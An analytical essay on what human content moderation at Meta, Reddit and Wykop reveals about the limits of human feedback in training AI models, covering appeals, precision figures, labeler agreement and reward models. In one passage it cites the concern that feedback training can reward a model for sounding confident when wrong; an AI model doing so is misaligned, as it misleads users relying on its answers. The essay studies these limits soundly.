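# What human content moderation reveals about the limits of human feedback for AI training

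## How moderation and human feedback work

Content moderation is deciding whether posts, comments and accounts break a platform's rules. At the large social media companies, software makes most of these decisions and human moderators make the rest. Many moderators work for vendors, which are outside companies that employ or contract them on the platform's behalf. In January 2022, before it turned to AI reviewers, Facebook and Instagram's owner Meta counted over 15,000 reviewers at its partner companies, working at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages.

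Developers of AI models buy a similar kind of labour. A rater reads what a model has written and compares, scores or labels it, and the developer trains the model on the results. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people judge favourably. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called it the central method for adapting leading language models after their initial training on text.

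Moderators and raters are both labelers who look at an item, consult written instructions (the guideline) and record a judgment. Platforms have run moderation for about two decades, and their appeals and published rulings show how it works in a way that AI developers' records so far do not show for rating. Whether moderation can reveal much about rating depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### One post on a platform

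In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page a Taliban spokesman's announcement that schools and colleges for women and girls in Afghanistan would reopen in March. The post drew about 300 views. The Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, recounts in full what followed in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022).

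Facebook's public rule banned "praise" of organisations that Meta had designated as dangerous, including the Taliban. Praise included speaking positively about such a group or giving it a sense of achievement. The rule allowed users to report on these groups, but Meta removed posts by default when the user's intention was unclear.

Moderators also work from internal guidelines that the public does not see. In one of these, Known Questions, Meta told moderators to treat as praise anything that "makes people think more positively about" a designated group. This test is broader than the public one because it depends on the effect on readers rather than the writer's intent. An accurate report that the Taliban had promised to reopen girls' schools could easily count as praise. Meta admitted to the Board that its guidance for moderators did not define "reporting on".

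On 20 January a user clicked "report post" and then abandoned the form. The click alone triggered a classifier, a machine-learning tool for spotting violations, which flagged the post as a possible violation and sent it to human review. Meta ranks content awaiting review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Before the company adopted this ranking, its reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on content users had reported, much of it trivial or clearly harmless. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer judges a queue of posts one by one and can pass hard cases to specialists.

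An Urdu-speaking moderator judged the newspaper's post to be praise and removed it the same day. Meta added strikes against the page's administrator, which blocked that person from creating public content for three days. The moderator only had to record the category of the violation. When the Board asked why the decision had gone wrong, Meta could not explain.

The instructions given to reviewers seem a likelier cause than a lack of preparation. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practise on a copy of the review system. But Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, since this reduces subjectivity and bias and keeps the policy workable at scale. That is a reasonable aim for a company that wants thousands of people to decide alike, but it discourages moderators from weighing the context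 that makes a post journalism.

A senior reviewer then checks some of the labeler's decisions in a quality audit. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described a weekly audit of a sample of decisions and regular audits of the auditors. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says that a sample is audited "on a regular basis" and acknowledges that judgments can vary where policies are not prescriptive enough. The audits may also help find gaps in policy, as Meta says, but an auditor who applies the same over-broad definition of praise as the labeler will mark the same wrong decision as correct.

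The newspaper's administrator appealed on 21 January, and a second Urdu-speaking moderator also found a violation. The post then entered another queue, which Meta uses to find and reverse wrongful removals. An automated score ranks posts in that queue by factors such as the sensitivity of the topic and the number of people likely to see the post. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on the queue in mid-2022, and none of them reached this post. Meta looked at it again only when the Board picked the case. It then decided that the reporting exception applied and restored the post on 25 February.

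The Oversight Board said it understood why two moderators had read the post as praise, given Meta's instructions. Their agreement was therefore not evidence that they were right. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, Meta said it would revise its internal guidance on news reporting. It changed the policy in November 2023 and reported that it was tracking how accurately reviewers applied the exception for social and political discourse, but the Board later noted that Meta had not shared the results.

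Adding more reviewers does not always help either. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) concerns a freelance journalism page with about 90,000 followers. After two users reported the page, one moderator took it down and also removed four posts, which nobody had reported, as hateful conduct. None of the posts attacked anyone. On appeal, Meta's system assigned each post two reviews, under a scheme designed to get a majority of consistent decisions from different reviewers. Six moderators, including the one who had made the original decisions, handled the eight reviews, and all four removals stood. Meta blamed the failed reviews on a "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and on a software fault that closed cases automatically when a moderator stepped away from an open task. It could not establish how many of the eight reviews a person had completed. The appeal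 over the page closed without any review.

The Board asked Meta to stop moderators from hearing appeals against their own decisions. Meta replied in its *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025, updated January 2026) that some of its appeal workflows already prevented this. It said it would study whether to extend the restriction, but warned that doing so could add complexity and delay.

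Users in the European Union can also take disputes to certified bodies outside the companies under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, including complaints about content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

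### One pair of answers in training

Here is an invented example of the other job. A user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model produces two answers. Answer A names bleach and ammonia, explains that together they give off toxic gas, and says what to do if it happens. Answer B declines to discuss dangerous chemicals.

Before a rater sees the pair, the developer and its vendor agree on guidelines. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract, around $500,000, might run for six weeks, with data delivered weekly. The early weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the data from them. The answers usually come from a recent version of the model in training, because models write differently and judgments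 about one are less useful for correcting another.

The rater compares the two answers and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie. When developers train on the results, they commonly keep only which answer won, called a preference label, and discard how much better it was. The label is a relative judgment, so the winning answer may still be wrong, as Lambert points out.

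The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians who worked on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. If A leads by 1, P is about 0.73, and if A leads by 3, it is about 0.95. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. A score by itself therefore does not mean that an answer is good or safe.

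Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is −ln(P), where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, the adjustment narrows the gap between the scores. If 100 raters judged the cleaning-products pair and 73 chose A, the best fit would be a gap of about 1.

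That gap would be the same whether the other 27 had clicked carelessly, misread the guideline, or held a considered view that a chatbot should avoid the subject of toxic gas. The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for who judged it. Casper and colleagues describe the standard account of feedback similarly, as one human with one set of wishes plus random noise, and they acknowledge that reality departs from it in several ways.

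In the last step, optimisation, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to raise its average score. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts too far from its starting version. They may then repeat the cycle with fresh labels. No rater reads most of the answers produced during optimisation, so the chatbot is in effect trained on predicted approval. Casper and colleagues warn that such training can reward a model for sounding confident when it is wrong, if raters favour confidence.

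### Safety labels, and where people remain in 2026

A safety label records whether a rater judged a prompt or an answer harmful or acceptable under a guideline, without comparing it to another. In the example, A and B might both be labelled acceptable, even though most people would find A far more useful. If both answers had given directions for gassing a neighbour, a preference label would still have marked one as better, and only safety labels would have marked both as harmful. Developers can use safety labels to train classifiers that screen prompts and answers, to teach a model when to refuse, or to test a finished model.

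Safety labeling is therefore much closer to moderation than preference labeling is. A safety labeler checks whether one item complies with one rule. Findings about moderators should apply fairly directly to safety labels, but applying them to preference labels takes an extra step of inference.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the method of collecting it. Much of the signal clearly comes from other sources. A program can check the answer to a math problem, or whether a poem follows an instruction such as starting every sentence with the letter g, so no rater is needed to pick the correct response. For other tasks, a model called an AI judge can apply a guideline and compare responses in place of a person, often using a rubric, which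 is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Many teams new to RLHF use no human data at all.

People still contribute at several points. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce data for the most popular language models and that, apart from giving preferences, they now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Ordinary users add labels when they pick the better of two chatbot answers or click a thumbs-up, though a company may use these labels only to evaluate its models. People also write the guidelines and rubrics that AI judges apply. A badly drafted criterion can affect every label the judge produces, much as the definition of praise misled both Urdu-speaking moderators.

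### How far the two jobs match

Content moderators and AI raters both face cases that their guidelines don't resolve. Meta had a rule on praise and an exception for reporting, but no instruction for a news report that happened to reflect well on the Taliban. A rater with a long list of priorities will eventually have to choose between a more helpful answer and a more cautious one, and guess which priority the developer cares about more. Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions a second arbitrary choice, after the choice of raters, and found no public research on its effects as of 2023.

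Both jobs also involve a large volume of work. Meta refers to millions of reviewer decisions. Casper and colleagues observe that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Vendors act as intermediaries between the workers and the companies that use their work. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly failing to deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

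In both moderation and human feedback, other people check the labeler. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI selected raters for their agreement with its own researchers' judgments. Platforms audit moderators by comparing their decisions with a senior reviewer's reading of the policy. These checks can catch careless work, but they can't show that the company's own judgment is right, and selecting for agreement may remove the people who would have objected to it.

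Unlike a preference label, a moderator's decision falls on a particular person, who learns of it and can appeal. The newspaper got its post back because someone knew it was gone. A rater's choice is averaged with many thousands of others, and a user who later gets a worse answer can't trace it to a label. Averaging protects the model against random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not against systematic errors, where labelers lean the same way because of a shared guideline or habit. So a single wrong decision usually does more damage in moderation, while a shared bias may do more damage in training, where it can affect answers to people who never saw the responses being compared.

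Moderators and raters also see different content. Meta's ranking sends severe and viral content to moderators first, and its software handles many of the simple cases, so moderators increasingly review the worst and hardest material. Raters may spend much of their day comparing pairs of competent answers to dull questions. Raters who do safety work are the exception, since they have to read harmful prompts and answers to label them.

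### Moderators' decisions as training data

At Meta, moderation and human feedback for AI training have begun to merge. By November 2024, the company said it used every reviewer decision to train its technology, which then chiefly meant classifiers. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, says that language models had taken over half of all requests for human review and had been trained partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. The Decoder also says that the models learn from past human decisions, but it relies on the same Financial Times report, so the claim about appeals has a single origin. That claim fits Meta's earlier statement well enough to be credible. Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that Meta and some of its staff disagree about how well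 the AI reviewers perform.

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) that its experts still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. Before deploying an AI reviewer, Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced human reviewers. Human judgment therefore supplies some of the training data and the standard for evaluating the AI.

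Appeal decisions may be unreliable training data, even though they concern contested cases and a second person has usually reviewed them. In the Somaliland case, the appeal records would have contained up to eight confirmations that four harmless posts were hateful. A software fault may have produced some of these, and Meta's tools recorded little about how any reviewer had reached a decision. It is not public whether those records were used to train a model. If similar records were used, no one could tell from the label alone whether a moderator had considered the post carefully, had been tired, or had been away from the desk when the task closed automatically.

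Four problems affect the people who produce such labels and, through them, the platforms and models that depend on their work. An error is a decision that the guideline, read correctly, does not support. Inconsistency is when two labelers, or the same labeler on different days, decide the same case differently. Psychological harm comes from long exposure to disturbing material. The last problem is the terms that vendors and their clients set for outsourced work: its pay, targets, secrecy and job insecurity.

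## Company records and appeals as measures of moderation error

To count errors, someone has to judge what the right decision would have been. Platforms do this by having other reviewers reassess the content in a sample of past decisions. Appeals also produce a second judgment, but only when someone contests the first. Both sources now provide large and recent numbers, but neither gives a clean error rate for human moderators.

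### Meta's precision figures

Precision is the share of the items a platform acted on that really broke a rule. Meta published its first worldwide precision figure in December 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that mistakes made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This rate is much lower because the total includes the 99% or more of posts that Meta left alone. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

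At the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers sample content that Meta has acted on and label each item as violating or not. Meta acknowledges that these reviewers also make mistakes, so two may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The company then reports the result with a 95% confidence interval to account for sampling error.

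The extra labelers greatly reduce errors from carelessness. If each labeler is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if they all learned the same wrong reading of a rule in training, the majority will be wrong as often as each of them is, no matter how many labelers are added. The 95% range does not account for a shared misreading like the one in the Hyderabad case.

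Meta says the 91% figure reflects its "systems and reviewers" together, and software makes most of the decisions, so the figure is not a score for moderators alone. Moderators could be much better or much worse than the average, and no one outside the company could tell.

### Accuracy when violations are rare

Suppose a moderator correctly judges 95% of violating posts and 95% of acceptable ones, and reviews 10,000 posts, of which 100 (1%) break a rule. The moderator removes 95 of the 100 violating posts, but also wrongly removes 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Only 95 of the 590 removals are justified, so precision is about 16%.

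The moderator's accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is still 95%. A colleague who approved every post without looking would have an accuracy of 99% but a recall (the share of rule-breaking posts caught) of zero.

Moderators rarely work through random posts. Classifiers and user reports pick out suspicious ones first, and the same moderator's precision changes enormously with the mix:

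| Share of posts that break a rule | Precision of a moderator who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 35% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% |

A moderator who was right 95% of the time would have a precision of 91%, about what Meta reports, if 35% of the queue broke a rule. A moderator who was right only 80% of the time would have the same precision if 72% of the queue did. So even a precision figure for human decisions alone would not show how accurate the moderators were unless the platform also published how much of their queue broke a rule.

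Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argued for this reason that the Act's requirement for indicators of "accuracy" should be read as a requirement for precision and recall. The largest platforms must now report all three. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, which cover automated moderation in the second half of 2025. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content and a recall of 0.15%. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, which means that its software missed almost half of what it should have caught despite the reported accuracy of 100%.

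Facebook's 96% figure for software and Meta's worldwide overall figure of 91% cover different places and perhaps different kinds of action, so comparing them doesn't show that human moderators lower the average.

Even accuracy figures from the same company may not be comparable. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, but its next report, in the new EU format, gave 91.8%. The two figures may well measure different things. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), points out that EU law does not say how to compute accuracy. A company could use the share of decisions that were not overturned on appeal, and then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

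Recall is the harder of the two measures to obtain, because someone has to search for violations in the content that the platform left up. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a labeler has to read about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations. Wei and colleagues tested a method in simulation that requires less labeling. A classifier sorts posts into groups by how suspicious they look, people label a larger share of the suspicious ones, and the calculation weights each group by its true share of all posts.

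When violations are rare, their rarity distorts measures of moderation error. The same problem should affect safety labels wherever harmful prompts are a small part of what raters see. It doesn't affect preference labels, because raters pick a winner from every pair of answers and so have no rare class to find.

### Figures on human reviewers alone

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall for content that software removed. Companies "may" add information on the accuracy of their human reviewers, but they don't have to. Facebook, for example, must report how well its software does in Maltese, but not how often its Maltese-speaking moderators are wrong.

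In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design platform Canva, argues that lawmakers asked for the wrong numbers. Davy separates counts of what a platform did (posts removed, appeals received) from measures that need a person to judge whether it acted correctly. The Digital Services Act mainly requires counts. Davy traces this to a questionnaire in which the European Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily. The final list of required metrics closely resembled the questionnaire's options.

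A group of experts that Facebook commissioned to write a report had made the same criticism in 2019. They urged the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions, and warned against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

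Facebook had a point, because when a rule can fairly be read two ways, someone has to choose which reading to call an error. But that is also a reason to publish how much of the content is ambiguous. When Meta's two labelers disagree about a sampled item, a third breaks the tie. The rate of ties gives some indication of ambiguity, and Meta could report it next to precision.

Part of Davy's complaint is out of date, since Meta now publishes precision and the EU's forms require precision and recall for automated removals. The complaint still applies to human decisions.

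Vendors score their human reviewers because clients demand it. Outsource Accelerator, a news site for the outsourcing industry, relayed a report that Facebook's contract with the vendor Cognizant set an accuracy target of 98% and that Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, consistently missed it. The story is some years old and did not include the actual scores. Such records seldom become public. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees at Cognizant's Phoenix site, all of whom had signed agreements not to discuss their work for Facebook.

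A target of 98% also means little without a definition of a mistake. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, counts an error when a moderator takes the wrong action or cites the wrong policy. It also counts technical errors, in which the moderator decides correctly on the information available but some information is missing or a bug spoils the result. A moderator who removed a violent post under the bullying rule could lose marks in such an audit, while Meta's precision figure might well count the removal as correct. The guide adds that some errors do much more harm than others. Banning someone who hasn't logged in for years matters less than banning a large company that depends on the platform, but a simple error rate counts the two equally.

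In practice, an accuracy score measures how often the moderator and the auditor agreed. A 2020 report on outsourced moderation from New York University's Stern School of Business found that moderators' disputes with auditors took up time and attention and helped make the workplace rancorous. Some of those disputes must have been about pride or pay. Others were probably about rules that two competent people could read differently, and in those cases the score counted the auditor's reading as correct.

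### Appeals

Appeals are a check from outside the audit, because the person whose post was removed decides whether to contest the decision. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU have appealed about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Act began to apply, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them.

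A platform that reverses 30% of appealed decisions can have a much lower overall error rate, because users may be more likely to appeal when the platform was wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. If 40% of the wronged users appeal, and 10% of the 9,000 users whose posts did break a rule also appeal, the platform receives 400 appeals from the first group and 900 from the second. If the second review is perfect, the platform reverses 400 of 1,300 appeals, or 31%, even though only 10% of its removals were mistakes.

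Appeals can also hide errors. Many people never appeal, and those who do may get a second reviewer who repeats the first one's mistake, as in Hyderabad. Davy gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Meta had probably begun to remove more innocent posts, but the appeals cannot show how many more, because willingness to appeal varies so much between people and groups.

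Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that takes disputes from EU users, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Nearly all disputes over suspended accounts ended this way. Including these default decisions would give an overturn rate of 88%, but that rate would mainly measure how often platforms failed to supply the content.

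Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where its staff could look at the content. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up. It was 35% for suspended accounts, though there were fewer than 150 of these cases.

These cases are even less like a random sample than the platforms' internal appeals. A user has to know that the Centre exists and fill in a form. Almost half of the reviewed disputes about content left up came from three organisations that monitor hate speech, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Such groups look for posts that moderation has missed, partly to document the problem. Without the three organisations' cases, the overturn rate for content left up would fall to a little under 60%.

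The Centre applies each platform's own policies, taking human rights into account, so in principle it makes much the same judgement as the platform's reviewers. Yet of the more than 1,000 decisions it issued in the three groups' cases, it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. They rejected the others or did not answer. The platforms may have ignored violations they recognised, or they may have thought the Centre had misread the rules. In the second case, the 59% measures how often the Centre and the platforms disagreed, and calling it an error rate assumes the Centre was right.

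Agarwal and colleagues found a more defensible use for appeals. They treat successful ones as a minimum count of mistakes instead of an estimate of the total. Let R be the number of removals a platform reversed on appeal and F the number of wrongful removals. Then

R ≤ F

as long as each reversal concerns a different removal from the batch in question, and the second reviewer applied the same standard to the same evidence. People who never appeal can only make R smaller. An unrepresentative set of appeals therefore makes the minimum less informative, but it cannot make it false.

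In an invented example, a platform promises an error rate of no more than 3%, removes a million posts and then reverses 47,000 of the removals. By reversing them, it has admitted to an error rate of 4.7%, so it broke its promise even if its audits found a lower rate. Some reversals may have been favours to users or mistakes themselves, but the conclusion holds unless that was true of more than 36% of them.

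The same reasoning sets an upper limit on recall. A post is a confirmed miss if the platform had left it up and then removes it after a user reports it. A platform with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses cannot have a recall above 88%, even if every removal was correct.

Agarwal and colleagues present this as theory and report no results from Meta's records. The test also needs the company to declare a target in advance, which EU law does not require. A lack of successful appeals does not show that moderation is good, since a company can reduce them by refusing more appeals. The most serious weakness, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test cannot detect a misreading of policy that everyone shares. If the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misunderstand a policy in the same way, audited precision rises and successful appeals fall.

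### When better training changes the measurement

Meta's figures for prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material, also depend on people labeling samples. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta said this was largely because it had improved reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labeled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) had similarly reported that better measurement raised the figure for nudity on Instagram with "no actual increase in views".

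In the fourth quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half between the midpoints, and Meta again attributed the change to reviewer training and workflows. If the content itself hadn't changed and the retrained reviewers were right, the earlier labels had missed about a third of the nudity that people were seeing. This is a rough inference from one kind of content, and the new workflows may account for some of the change. But it suggests that the labels Meta had been treating as the truth were biased towards leniency, which taking more samples would not have fixed.

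The measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook then fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and that may be correct. However, Meta had also announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onward. If enforcement and measurement both changed in the same half-year, attributing the fall to enforcement alone would require a sample that people labeled in the old way.

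The quality of these check labels matters more as software takes over the first decision. Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires a person to do so, and that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the systems decide them.

AI developers face the same difficulty when they check their raters. They often use gold questions, which are test items with known answers mixed in with the ordinary work. On a question of taste or safety, the answer counts as known only because somebody at the developer or the vendor chose it. A rater who gives another answer may have been careless, or may have read the guideline differently from the person who wrote the answer.

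Developers can test a reward model in a similar way, on pairs of answers that people have already compared. The model's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the answer people preferred higher. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and in 100 of them the raters picked the longer answer although the shorter one was better. A reward model that judged every pair correctly would score 90%, while one that had learned the raters' bias toward longer answers would score 100%, so a developer choosing by score would pick the biased model. Random mistakes in the test labels distort this comparison less, because they tend to lower both models' scores by similar amounts.

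That result follows from how the score works and doesn't show how often real test sets contain a shared mistake of this size. Tasks that a program can check don't have this problem. On other tasks, a model's score could plausibly change the way Instagram's nudity figures did. If a developer retrained the people labeling its safety tests, the score might drop even though the model had not changed. For moderation, Agarwal and colleagues recommend more varied evaluators, deliberately difficult test cases and regularly refreshed test sets, which they expect to reduce shared blind spots but not remove them.

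## Studies of whether moderators agree with one another

To measure agreement, researchers give two moderators the same posts and count how often their decisions match. They don't need to know which decisions were right. Matching decisions are weak evidence of accuracy, since the two moderators in the Hyderabad case agreed and were both wrong. Disagreement is more informative because, if a rule has one correct answer for each post, at least one of two moderators who disagree must be wrong. A pair who disagree on 20% of posts therefore have error rates that average at least 10%.

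### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement looks impressive when most posts are harmless. Suppose two moderators each remove 10% of posts and agree on 90%. If each had picked posts at random, both would remove 1% of the posts and both would keep 81%, so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For this pair, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

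If two moderators review the same 1,000 posts and each removes 100, but only 50 posts are on both lists, they agree on 90% of the posts. Kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.44, because chance agreement would be 82%. The low figure reflects a real problem, since the other moderator would have kept half the posts that each one removed. If each moderator removed half of all posts and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of posts as well as on the moderators, so figures from different samples are only roughly comparable. Fleiss' kappa, a common variant, handles more than two labelers.

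### Reddit's volunteer moderators

On Reddit, volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of each forum, or subreddit. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of only two studies that had tried to measure directly how often these moderators disagree.

*Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse* (Lucas, Alm and Bailey, 2019) combined a survey about moderation habits with a task in which people labeled forum comments. The moderators came from Reddit's science community, according to Lucas's 2019 master's thesis, *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*. According to Koshy and colleagues, two moderators labeled each of 222 comments and disagreed on 23% of them, with a kappa of 0.46.

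The other study concerns r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues approached 20 subreddits, but only this one agreed to take part in the whole study, which included sharing its private moderation records. Four of its 19 moderators labeled 134 old comments, with two moderators labeling each comment. The researchers chose some comments that had been reported and removed, some that had been removed without a report, some that had been reported but left up, and 20 that had never been reported or removed.

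The paper gives the disagreement rate as both 14% and 16%, and *Venire* later gave it as 13%. The highest and lowest figures differ by about four of the 134 comments, which is less than the uncertainty from such a small sample. Given the mix of comments, the moderators probably marked about half as violations, which would put kappa near 0.7. Agreement was clearly higher than in the science community, though the paper calls the result preliminary.

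The same four moderators disagreed with the subreddit's actual decisions on these comments 26% of the time. If they were typical of the team and labeled as they normally would, this rate should have been close to the 14% rate at which they disagreed with one another. Perhaps the four who volunteered think more alike than the full team does. The survey may also have affected their labels, since they found its layout confusing and it lacked the pressure of a real queue. Ordinary users who judged the same comments disagreed with one another 28% of the time and with the actual decisions 30% of the time. The moderators therefore disagreed with one another about half as often as users did, but matched their own team's decisions only slightly more often.

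Moderators may not notice when they disagree. In interviews for *Venire*, five of eight volunteer moderators said that disagreements were rare. One of them, from r/ChangeMyView, pointed out that moderators seldom know about each other's decisions.

### What moderation logs record

Moderation logs can cover far more decisions than a survey. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years in 24 subreddits that publish their logs. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

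Much of that involved software. The paper reports that 54% of the actions in disputed cases came from cases with only human moderators, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, and under 8% began and ended with a human. These breakdowns are hard to reconcile. Disputes purely between people could make up about 7% of all logged actions according to the first, or about 1% according to the second.

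Both figures are far below the 14% and 23% from the surveys, which makes sense because a log shows a disagreement only if a second moderator looks at the item and acts. If the second moderator disagrees but lets the decision stand, the case counts as undisputed. One moderator told the *Venire* researchers that the team tries to back each other's decisions even when they disagree. An older study of the technology site Slashdot, which Koshy and colleagues cite, found that moderators who reviewed one another's decisions called 92% of them fair, but a reviewer can call a decision fair even if they would have made a different one.

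When one person reversed another's decision in the Reddit logs, the person who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues read this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It could equally mean that junior moderators hesitate to overrule senior ones, and the logs contain no separate measure of who was right. The 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the rates may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

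### Five votes on each report

As part of normal moderation at Wykop.pl, a Polish site similar to Reddit, five of the 14 moderators independently assess each reported item, and the majority decides. The moderators come from the site's users and receive training. *BAN-PL* (Kołos, Okulska and colleagues, 2023) reports that, according to Wykop, 3–2 splits are rare and most votes end 5–0 or 4–1.

A 4–1 vote still contains a good deal of disagreement, because four of the ten possible pairs of voters disagree. Wykop has not given the exact shares of 5–0 and 4–1 votes, but if each made up half, two randomly chosen moderators would agree 80% of the time. About half of what users report breaks the rules, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.6.

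Kołos and colleagues got almost the same figure in a separate test. They asked three of the moderators to label 134 tweets from an existing collection, all of which earlier labelers had judged harmful. The moderators found only 40% of them offensive, and their agreement averaged 0.59 on two versions of kappa, which means that two moderators disagreed on about one tweet in five. The researchers had expected higher agreement from people with the same training, and noted that the moderators couldn't see the surrounding conversation as they normally do. The tweets also came from another platform, so the test doesn't show how well the moderators agree on Wykop's own content.

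How often labelers are unanimous depends partly on how many of them label each item. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, describe four public datasets of moderation labels in which the labelers were unanimous on between 0.5% and 36% of items. The dataset at 0.5% had about 32 labelers per item, while the others had five or six. If each labeler independently sided with the usual view 90% of the time, five would be unanimous on 59% of items and 32 on 3%. The labelers also used four- or five-point scales, which make unanimity harder to reach than a choice between keeping and removing an item.

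### How far a written rule helps

A more direct way to test a rule is to have the same people judge the same posts with and without it. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, did this with 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had removed, most of them about the Palestinian–Israeli conflict. The researchers hired 106 labelers from Arab countries through a crowdsourcing platform, and ten judged each post. The labelers first checked the post against an Arabic summary of Facebook's public rules, which had 24 categories, and then said whether they personally thought it should be removed.

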